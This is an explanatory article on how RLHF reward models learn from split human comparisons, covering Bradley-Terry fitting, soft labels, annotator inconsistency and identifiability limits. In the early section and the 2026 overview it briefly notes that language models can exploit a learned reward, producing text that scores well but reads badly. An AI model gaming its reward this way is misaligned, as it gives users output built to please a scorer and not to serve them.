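# Disagreement in reward models: soft labels, the limits of Bradley-Terry and Gaussian alternatives

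## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to train another model, usually the language model behind a chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because they can't write a program to test for many of the qualities people want in an answer, such as tact or the right amount of detail, but a person can compare two answers and pick the better one. When people disagree about which answer is better, what the reward model learns depends on what developers record about each comparison and on the formula they fit to those records.

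### From comparisons to a trained language model

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces RLHF to problems whose goals are hard to write down. The process starts from a language model that already follows instructions, and it has three steps.

Developers first collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and says which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Comparisons are easier to gather than ideal answers, since most people find it simpler to judge two responses than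 to write an ideal one.

Developers then build the reward model, usually by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network so that the response the annotator preferred gets the higher number.

In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the language model. The reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and training that pushes its score too hard can end in text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model and maximise the average of

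r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the language model in training and π_ref the model it started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

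where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The odds of one response over another thus grow exponentially with the gap between their scores. With β = 1, a lead of 2 points multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use the scores, without changing the language model. The model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, used it with N = 100 to see how the choices of several reward models differed on the same prompts. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. That is true for best-of-N, but under the penalised objective above, the size of the gaps between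 scores matters too, because stretching some gaps more than others changes how much probability each response gains.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons. DPO uses the same link between scores and choices as most reward models.

### The Bradley-Terry model

That link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank sports teams from match results. For two responses A and B with scores r_A and r_B,

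P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the reward margin, r_A − r_B. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 2 gives 0.88.

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function σ rather than some other S-shaped curve. Each response has a fixed score r, and an annotator perceives that score plus a random amount g, which represents the annotator's own bias about that response. The annotator prefers A when r_A + g_A > r_B + g_B, or equivalently when g_B − g_A < r_A − r_B. If the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right), all with the same scale, then their difference follows a logistic distribution. The probability that this difference falls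 below r_A − r_B is exactly σ(r_A − r_B).

The shared scale is a substantive assumption because it gives a bland response and a polarising one the same amount of noise, so responses can differ only in their scores. (Using a common scale of 2 instead of 1 would simply double every fitted score.) Replacing the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's 1927 model, the ancestor of the Gaussian reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader model with random scores. Sun and colleagues add that the Bradley-Terry formula also follows from fixed scores and a comparison that is partly random. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether annotators differ from one another or each annotator is inconsistent.

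To fit the model, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a comparison with a winner w and a loser l, it is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

averaged over all comparisons, with the natural logarithm. A winner that leads by 1 costs 0.31. Equal scores cost 0.69, and a winner that trails by 1 costs 1.31.

Both the probability and the loss contain the two scores only as a difference. Adding 100 to r_A and to r_B changes neither, so no quantity of comparisons can reveal where zero lies. Since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without any effect on the fit. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained a language model, came across this in practice. They ran an open Bradley-Terry reward model over three public datasets of comparisons:

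| Dataset | Mean score, preferred responses | Mean score, rejected responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

Rejected responses in the Arena data score about 16 points higher than preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers, because the scores have no common zero point. The training comparisons bear only on the gap between preferred and rejected scores within each row.

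### Hard labels and soft labels

The loss above assumes that each comparison has one winner. But if five annotators compare A with B, three might prefer A and two might prefer B.

A hard label keeps only the winner, here A. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, taking the majority vote is standard practice. The loss is

−log σ(r_A − r_B)

and it would be the same if all five had chosen A.

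A soft label keeps the fraction, here 0.6. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as the mean of the individual votes, with 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. The cross-entropy loss now has a term for each side:

−0.6 · log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.4 · log σ(r_B − r_A)

The two losses pull in different directions once the reward model has the majority right:

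| Margin r_A − r_B | Predicted share preferring A | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

With the hard label, a bigger reward margin for the preferred response always lowers the loss. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, where the predicted probability that annotators prefer that response equals its share of the vote.

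Developers can get the same effect without computing fractions by entering the five votes as five separate training examples, three with A as the winner and two with B. The average loss over these examples equals the soft-label loss. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotation.

A soft label from five people is a rough estimate of what a larger population would choose. If that population were split evenly, five annotators drawn at random would divide 3 to 2, one way or the other, about 62% of the time. Even if 80% of the population preferred A, exactly three of the five would choose it about 20% of the time. Real datasets often have fewer than five votes per comparison. In the human-labelled datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, the average ranged from 3.5 to about 7.6 annotators per comparison.

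Many annotation forms let people answer that neither response is better, and a common convention counts such a tie as half a vote for each side. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on teaching AI agents what to keep private, similarly averages votes on a scale from −2 to +2, with a tie at the midpoint, 0. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses the convention in scoring, giving half credit when an automatic judge calls a tie between a better and a worse item. Half-votes are convenient, but they hide how many people preferred each response. Two votes for A, one for B and two ties also come to 0.6, although only one of those five people preferred B. Halpern and colleagues left tie votes out of one of their datasets, MultiPref.

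### Measuring how well a reward model predicts people

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. It depends on whose preference counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues test against every annotator's label, so no model can score above 0.6 on a pair that annotators split 3 to 2. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so the predictions of 0.60 and 0.90 in the table above count equally.

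Cross-entropy is used to test reward models as well as to train them, and lower scores are better. On the 3-to-2 pair, a prediction of 0.90 scores 0.98 and a perfect prediction of 0.60 scores 0.67. Because even a perfect prediction scores well above zero on a divided pair, a flawless model will have a higher cross-entropy on a dataset with more disagreement.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probability and what people chose. Halpern and colleagues measure it against the fraction of annotators who chose the response, so the prediction of 0.90 scores (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.09, and a perfect prediction scores 0. Measured against each of the five votes and averaged, the same prediction scores 0.33, because the spread of the votes adds 0.24. Brier scores from the two conventions are therefore not comparable.

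Unlike the measures above, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) directly tests whether a reward model can tell which pairs divide people. To compute it, Zhang and colleagues first sort test pairs into those with significantly diverging preferences and those with high agreement. They then use the reward model to give each pair a number that should be higher for divided pairs. For a Bradley-Terry model, the number is higher when the margin between the two scores is smaller. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a higher number than a randomly chosen agreed pair. If two divided pairs have margins of 0.2 and 0.9, and three agreed pairs have margins of 0.6, 1.5 and 2.0, the divided pair has the smaller margin in five of the six possible matchups, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that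 the number tends to be higher for agreed pairs.

### Pairwise reward models in 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence. Much of the other reinforcement learning in that sequence rewards outputs that a program can verify, such as correct answers in mathematics or code that passes its tests. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to check this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry pairwise form as the dominant type of reward model.

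In Amazon's recipe, Chang and colleagues use a Bradley-Terry reward model only in the last of eight stages, because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a test suite and a late start gives the language model less time to exploit it. The stage still raised the win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

Other laboratories have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a score or a ranking. NVIDIA trained a 72-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and three months later used a generative one for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models with a generative model that works from written criteria. NVIDIA's stated reason in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is that generative reward models generalise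 better and are harder to exploit. Model size seems to affect how the two types compare. In the tests in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative models gained much more from growing to 32 billion.

Generative reward models can still use comparisons. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's generative reward model compares each new response with a fixed response from another company's model. Generative reward models also learn from human votes, so their developers must also decide how to record a split vote. *Nemotron 3 Nano* rewards its generative reward model for matching a reference ranking of two responses, whereas *PrivacyAlign* trains one to predict the annotators' mean vote.

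## Is disagreement between annotators preference or noise?

Five annotators can split 3 to 2 because three like short answers and two like long ones, and all five would vote the same way tomorrow. That split is information about their preferences, and a developer who wants to serve them should keep it. They can also split 3 to 2 because nobody cared much and the votes happened to fall that way. That split is noise, meaning it would probably come out differently if the same people voted again, and the developer would do better to average it away. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases. The evidence so far points to a mixture of preference and noise, but developers can't determine the proportions from the comparisons they usually collect.

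### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, annotators say which response is better and whether the preference is slight or significant, or they call a tie. In HelpSteer2, annotators score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues infer the preference from the difference between the two scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

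A pair counts as diverging when annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. For example, a pair is diverging if three annotators significantly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, but not if two slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
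| Annotators in total | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Agreement (weighted κ) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

Cohen's κ compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected if their answers were randomly shuffled. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The quadratic weighting used here squares the distance between two answers, so two strong preferences in opposite directions count as far more disagreement than a slight preference and a tie. A κ of 0.268 means that the squared disagreement in MultiPref was 73% of the chance level, compared with 61% in HelpSteer2.

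Those are low levels of agreement, but they don't separate preference from noise. Suppose that every pair had one response that everybody really preferred, and that each annotator picked the other by accident one time in ten. Four annotators would then split on about 34% of pairs, which isn't far below MultiPref's 39%. (This ignores ties and the requirement of a significant preference, which would exclude some of the accidents.)

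Zhang and colleagues therefore read the disputed pairs. They drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each to see whether they agreed on the causes. The list has ten categories:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
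| Underspecified task: the prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors: mistakes that annotators miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal against refusal: two ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Safety: whether to decline on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% |
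| Capabilities: whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |

Many of these disagreements are easy to understand. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response was a first-person description of such a server, and the other was just a command prompt.

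The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Errors in the responses still contribute to 24% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements, the third most common cause there. The causes also depend on the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why safety and refusal style cause disagreement there but don't appear in the HelpSteer2 sample.

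The table is good evidence that people had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence of why they voted as they did, because Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes themselves and didn't ask the annotators. They agreed moderately with each other on the full set of causes for a pair, with κ of 0.59 and 0.58. Two responses nearly always differ in length, for example, but that difference may not have decided anyone's vote. Even a real preference may not be stable, since the same person might like a long answer in the morning and dislike it at the end of a shift. Testing for stability requires asking the same person again.

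### Do annotators have a preference to report?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations don't express a preference. The argument starts from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The respondents have no opinion but answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant.

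Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. They may choose A over B but score B higher when rating both on a scale. They also react differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference partly reflects what a person cares about, but a change of wording or context can reverse it.

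Annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each would give the same answer next week, so checking whether each annotator is consistent over time would not reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the instructions in this case, whereas a real difference in values might call for personalised models.

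One study measured consistency using pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The pairs came from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. The study counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 20% of 683 PRISM pairs and 36% of 673 PluriHarms pairs. It also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both PRISM figures can be true only if the more inconsistent half of the annotators supplied about a third of the pairs or fewer, so the 20% is the safer guide to how often ratings shift.

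In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of measurement (such as a careless reading) and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

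These figures are not rates for annotation in general, because all 44 cases already had a gap of at least 15 points. They can illustrate inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is. The classification is also partly circular. The coders asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange and decided that no one could about greetings, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes.

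To test the effect of wording in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning, and 17% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to push a nuclear reactor past its alarms at 100 and a rephrased version at 0, which is hard to explain as a considered view. In four other pairs, one prompt should have seemed more harmful, but 8% of the paired ratings put it more than 15 points below the other. Seven pairs are weak evidence for a general rate.

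Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging annotators' ratings doesn't cancel out the noise in them, so the noise can still distort the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The difference in ratings could also come from the bounded scale, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Severe raters will therefore look more reliable even if they are no more thoughtful, and removing the others could then remove a more permissive opinion along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

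Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that a few careless workers are not the main cause. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

This evidence may not fully carry over to comparisons between two responses, because it consists entirely of ratings, and a rating can change when a choice wouldn't. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday gives inconsistent ratings but would pick the same winner in every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and their case is strongest for value-laden and ambiguous prompts. The question is hard to settle with existing comparison data because, as they point out, the same person rarely judges the same output twice in most preference datasets.

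### What a split vote leaves open

A typical dataset has no repeated judgements, only one forced choice per pair from each of several anonymous people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such votes leave undetermined. In their model each annotator has a stable type z, which could be a set of values, a taste or a way of reading the instructions. For a given pair, the annotator's private answer is +1 (prefers A), −1 (prefers B) or 0 (no strict preference, because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare), and it can vary between occasions. The average answer of type z is m(z), and the probability that type z answers 0 is a(z). Somebody who always prefers A has m = 1, and somebody who prefers A three times in four and B otherwise has m = 0.5.

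Three quantities then describe the population's view of the pair:

- μ, the average of m(z), is the overall direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m(z) across annotators, is the persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a(z), is the share of answers that express no preference.

If the form has only two buttons, an annotator whose private answer is 0 must still press one. Suppose that such people choose at random with equal probability. Then

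P(an annotator chooses A) = (1 + μ)/2

and the votes determine μ but say nothing more about τ and α than that they lie in this region:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A type can lean towards one response only as often as it has a preference, so |m(z)| ≤ 1 − a(z). Averaging over types gives the first line of the limits. Because m(z) lies between −1 and 1, m(z)² is at most |m(z)|, so the average of m(z)² is at most 1 − α. That average equals τ + μ², which gives the second line. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every point in the region, so no other analysis of the same votes could narrow it.

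An even split, with μ = 0, leaves the most room:

| Population behind a 50:50 vote | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, preferring A half the time and B half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal camps, each of which always prefers the same response | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 0 | 1 |

More votes don't help distinguish the three populations, since even a million votes would divide evenly in each. For any two populations that produce the same votes, a test that uses only those votes to tell them apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The distinction matters because a developer might want to average the waverers' votes, build personalised models for the two camps, and ask the third group a better question.

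This is the favourable case, because it assumes that people without a preference choose evenly. If they instead choose A with probability λ, the average vote, counting A as +1 and B as −1, becomes μ + (2λ − 1)α. Suppose half of all private answers are 0, the other half divide equally between A and B, and undecided people pick A 70% of the time because it is longer. The average vote is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is a 60:40 split in favour of A. The soft label would be 0.6, which could be mistaken for a majority preference even though the people with a preference are evenly divided.

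### Asking again and letting people abstain

Asking the same person twice reveals τ. Two votes from different annotators differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Two votes from an annotator of type z differ with probability (1 − m(z)²)/2, which averages to (1 − μ² − τ)/2 across the population. Subtracting one from the other gives

disagreement between annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2

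If people split 60:40 between A and B, two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If people also reverse their own choice 10% of the time when asked again, τ is twice the difference between these rates, 2 × (0.48 − 0.10) = 0.76. The maximum for this split is 0.96, so most of the disagreement is persistent. For example, 61% of people could prefer A and 39% prefer B, with each person choosing their preferred option about 95% of the time. If people instead reversed their choice 48% of the time, τ would be 0, and the split would reflect a weak preference for A that everyone shares.

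The repeated question still doesn't reveal α. In the example, up to 20% of the private answers could express no preference. Repeats also can't distinguish a population of waverers from one with no preferences, since both produce coin flips each time. An "I can't choose" button does distinguish them, because the share of people who press it estimates α directly. That button alone can't separate waverers from two firm camps, as neither group would use it. Saravanan and colleagues show that the two designs complement each other:

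| Data collected | Determines | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice per person | μ | τ and α |
| Forced choices, some repeated by the same person | μ and τ | α |
| One choice per person, with an option to abstain | μ and α | τ |
| Repeats and an option to abstain | μ, τ and α | Why people differ |

MultiPref's tie option partly addresses the third row. But a tie may mean "equally good" or "I can't compare these", and a single button records only the combined share of the two. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons would recover both shares.

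Estimating τ for a single pair takes a lot of data. Plugging the observed averages into the formula gives an estimate that is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where n is the number of ordinary votes. With five votes and a 60:40 population, the average error is 0.19, although a simple correction removes it. With 1,000 ordinary votes and 1,000 repeated judgements, the paper's general formula guarantees only a margin of ±0.28 at 95% confidence. That margin is deliberately cautious, but nobody is likely to collect so many votes on one pair anyway. It is more realistic to repeat a random sample of comparisons across a whole dataset. The identity holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages, and a modest number of repeats on each of many pairs could estimate how much disagreement persists overall.

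The method assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given that person's type. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are, which inflates τ. A gap between the two sessions would help, as would many other comparisons in between.

A high τ also doesn't show that people hold different values. It would be just as high if half of the annotators consistently read "helpful" as "thorough" and the other half read it as "concise". Saravanan and colleagues state that stable differences in how people apply the instructions count towards τ.

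Their tests used only artificial annotators, generated from the constructions in their own proofs, and the estimates behaved as the theorems predict. In one test, some populations called for averaging, some for personalising and some for asking again, but their votes all matched. A rule that used only forced choices stayed near chance at telling them apart, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three. This confirms the mathematics, but we still don't know how large τ or α is for real comparisons of chatbot responses.

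### Can comparisons reveal hidden types of annotator?

The results above concern one pair of responses at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that even the pattern across many pairs can't reveal the camps when each person contributes only one comparison, no matter how many people take part.

In this model, a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or formality. The weights, written β, differ between people, and each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If someone in the first group chooses A over B with probability p, someone in the second does so with probability 1 − p, so the average is 0.5 for every pair. A population divided over length therefore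 produces the same data as one divided over formality, or one with no preferences at all.

The same problem arises with uneven splits. Suppose 70% of people want brevity and 30% want length equally strongly. If the first group chooses A with probability p, the second chooses it with probability 1 − p, so the overall share choosing A is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. If instead 40% want brevity and the other 60% choose at random, the share is 0.4p + 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3 + 0.4p. No number of anonymous comparisons is therefore enough to distinguish a large dissenting minority from a group with no preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that anonymous comparisons also can't determine the average reward across users with different preferences.

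Asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal hidden types. For example, the responses might be long, medium and short, with a reward difference of 2 between neighbouring lengths for anyone who cares about length. If half the people prefer longer responses and half prefer shorter ones, the three responses receive about 44%, 12% and 44% of the choices. If nobody cares about length, each receives a third. The medium response's low share shows the division, because neither group likes it best. Comparing any two of the responses would produce a 50:50 split whether people were divided or indifferent.

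Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, for models of consumer choice, that one choice from each person is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, provided that there are at least three options and unlimited people. The theorem also requires that the features vary enough to separate one taste from another, that the responses people see are unrelated to their type, and that extreme weights are rare enough. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general rewards as an open question.

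They tried the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases that might describe them. An algorithm sorted the people into hidden types while training a language model for each type:

| Accuracy in predicting choices | Type 1 | Type 2 (opposite of type 1) | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
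| Three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| True types known, with more data | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Three options helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, and did slightly worse on the third. All the results fell well short of what was possible when the types were known. A theorem about unlimited data doesn't establish how quickly an algorithm will find the answer, so it would be premature to expect large gains just from adding a third response to the annotation form.

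The alternative is to collect many comparisons from each person and record who made them. If we knew a person's probability of choosing A for enough different pairs, we could solve for that person's weights. But we would need at least as many pairs as features, and a single choice gives only a rough idea of a probability. Zhang and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for their reward models, and its final layer has 4,096 features. They report that MultiPref's annotators labelled only about 225 pairs each, and HelpSteer2's about 75.

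## Why can a Bradley-Terry model show disagreement only as a smaller margin?

A soft label records how annotators split, and a Bradley-Terry model can learn to predict that split. But the model gives each response a single score and assumes the same amount of noise for every response, so training can match the split only by adjusting the reward margin, which is the difference between the two scores. The more evenly annotators split, the closer the two scores have to be, whatever the reason for the disagreement.

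### The best margin for a split vote

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and let m be the margin r_A − r_B. The soft-label loss for the pair is

L(m) = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), so the slope of the loss simplifies to

L′(m) = σ(m) − p

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. Training widens the margin while the prediction is below p and narrows it when the prediction is above p. The loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, and solving for m gives the log-odds of the vote:

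m = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share preferring A | Best margin | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |

A hard label sets p to 1. The slope of the loss is then σ(m) − 1, which is negative at every margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. In practice the margin stops growing because training ends or because the network also has to fit other comparisons.

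Soft labels don't remove this problem completely, since a unanimous vote also gives p = 1. If 85% of a population prefers A, the right margin is 1.73, but four annotators drawn at random will all choose A about 52% of the time, and only an infinite margin would fit their label exactly. A network that sees many similar pairs can average over their labels, which pulls its prediction back towards 0.85, unless it memorises individual labels.

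Margins are also hard to estimate when nearly everyone agrees. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the best margin by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound for fitted margins that grows in the same way, and conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

### Two meanings of a small margin

For a single pair, the margin and the vote share can each be calculated from the other. But the margin can mislead when it is read as a difference in quality. Annotators might split 50:50 on two explanations of photosynthesis that differ by a few words because they can hardly tell them apart. They might also split 50:50 between a limerick about photosynthesis and a formal paragraph because half love the limerick and half find it useless. Both pairs get a margin of 0. It doesn't matter which response a user receives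 from the first pair, but a random choice from the second disappoints half of the users.

Forced choices on a single pair can't separate these cases, as the previous section explained. The Bradley-Terry model also has no parameter for the missing information, so a developer who had collected it couldn't represent it in the model.

A small margin can reflect a mild preference as well as disagreement. Many annotation forms ask whether the preferred response is slightly or much better. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that Meta's Llama team collected four such grades for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded comparisons with the other two. They propose keeping every comparison and converting the grades into soft labels, with "slightly better" counting as 0.75 and "the same" as 0.5. In a Bradley-Terry model, the best margin for a label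 of 0.75 is 1.10. One person with a mild preference for A therefore produces the same target as four people with strong preferences who split 3 to 1 in favor of A.

Liu and colleagues would resolve this ambiguity by defining "slightly better" in the annotators' instructions to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the response. That gives the number a single meaning, but it asks annotators to estimate other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. An annotator who loves the limerick but knows that half of all people hate it should now answer "the same".

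They also prove that finer labels don't change the target. Any labelling scheme whose labels average out to the population's share, p, gives the same expected loss, and therefore the same best margins with unlimited data. Finer labels reduce the random error in a limited dataset, so the network can approach the same margin, ln(p/(1 − p)), with fewer comparisons.

### Margins have to add up

Adding a third answer can reveal disagreement that comparing only two does not show. Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the same prompt. C is a competent answer that nobody ranks last. P is a polarising answer that 50 people rank first and 37 rank last. B is a basic answer that few people rank first.

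| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | P | C | B |
| 13 | C | P | B |
| 29 | C | B | P |
| 8 | B | C | P |

Each person is consistent. If they vote on each pair, C beats B by 92 to 8, P beats B by 63 to 37, and C and P tie at 50 each.

The log-odds formula asks for a margin of 2.44 between C and B, and 0.53 between P and B. But the scores are just three numbers, so the margins between them have to add up:

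r_C − r_P = (r_C − r_B) − (r_P − r_B) = 2.44 − 0.53 = 1.91

A margin of 1.91 means that C beats P by 87 to 13, but they actually tie, so no three scores can reproduce all three votes.

If the three pairs have equal weight, the lowest average loss comes from scores of 1.47 for C, 1.03 for P and 0 for B:

| Pair | Actual share | Best margin for the pair alone | Fitted margin | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
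| C over B | 0.92 | 2.44 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| P over B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| C over P | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The fit puts P below C although they tie. It also makes the margin too small for the pair that people nearly agree on and too large for the two pairs that divide them, which is the opposite of what the formula for a single pair suggests. At the best fit, the errors for each response cancel out, so its average predicted share against the other two equals its average actual share. These averages are 0.71 for C, 0.565 for P and 0.225 for B. With equal weights, the scores therefore follow the Borda count, which is the average probability that a response is preferred to the others.

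More votes wouldn't help, since the calculation already uses the exact shares for the whole population. The fitted scores also depend on how often annotators see each pair. Extra comparisons of C with P would pull their scores together and make the predictions against B worse, whereas they would only make the estimates more precise if a Bradley-Terry model matched the population exactly. A developer might not notice the misfit, because the average loss is 0.576 and even perfect predictions would have a loss of 0.544.

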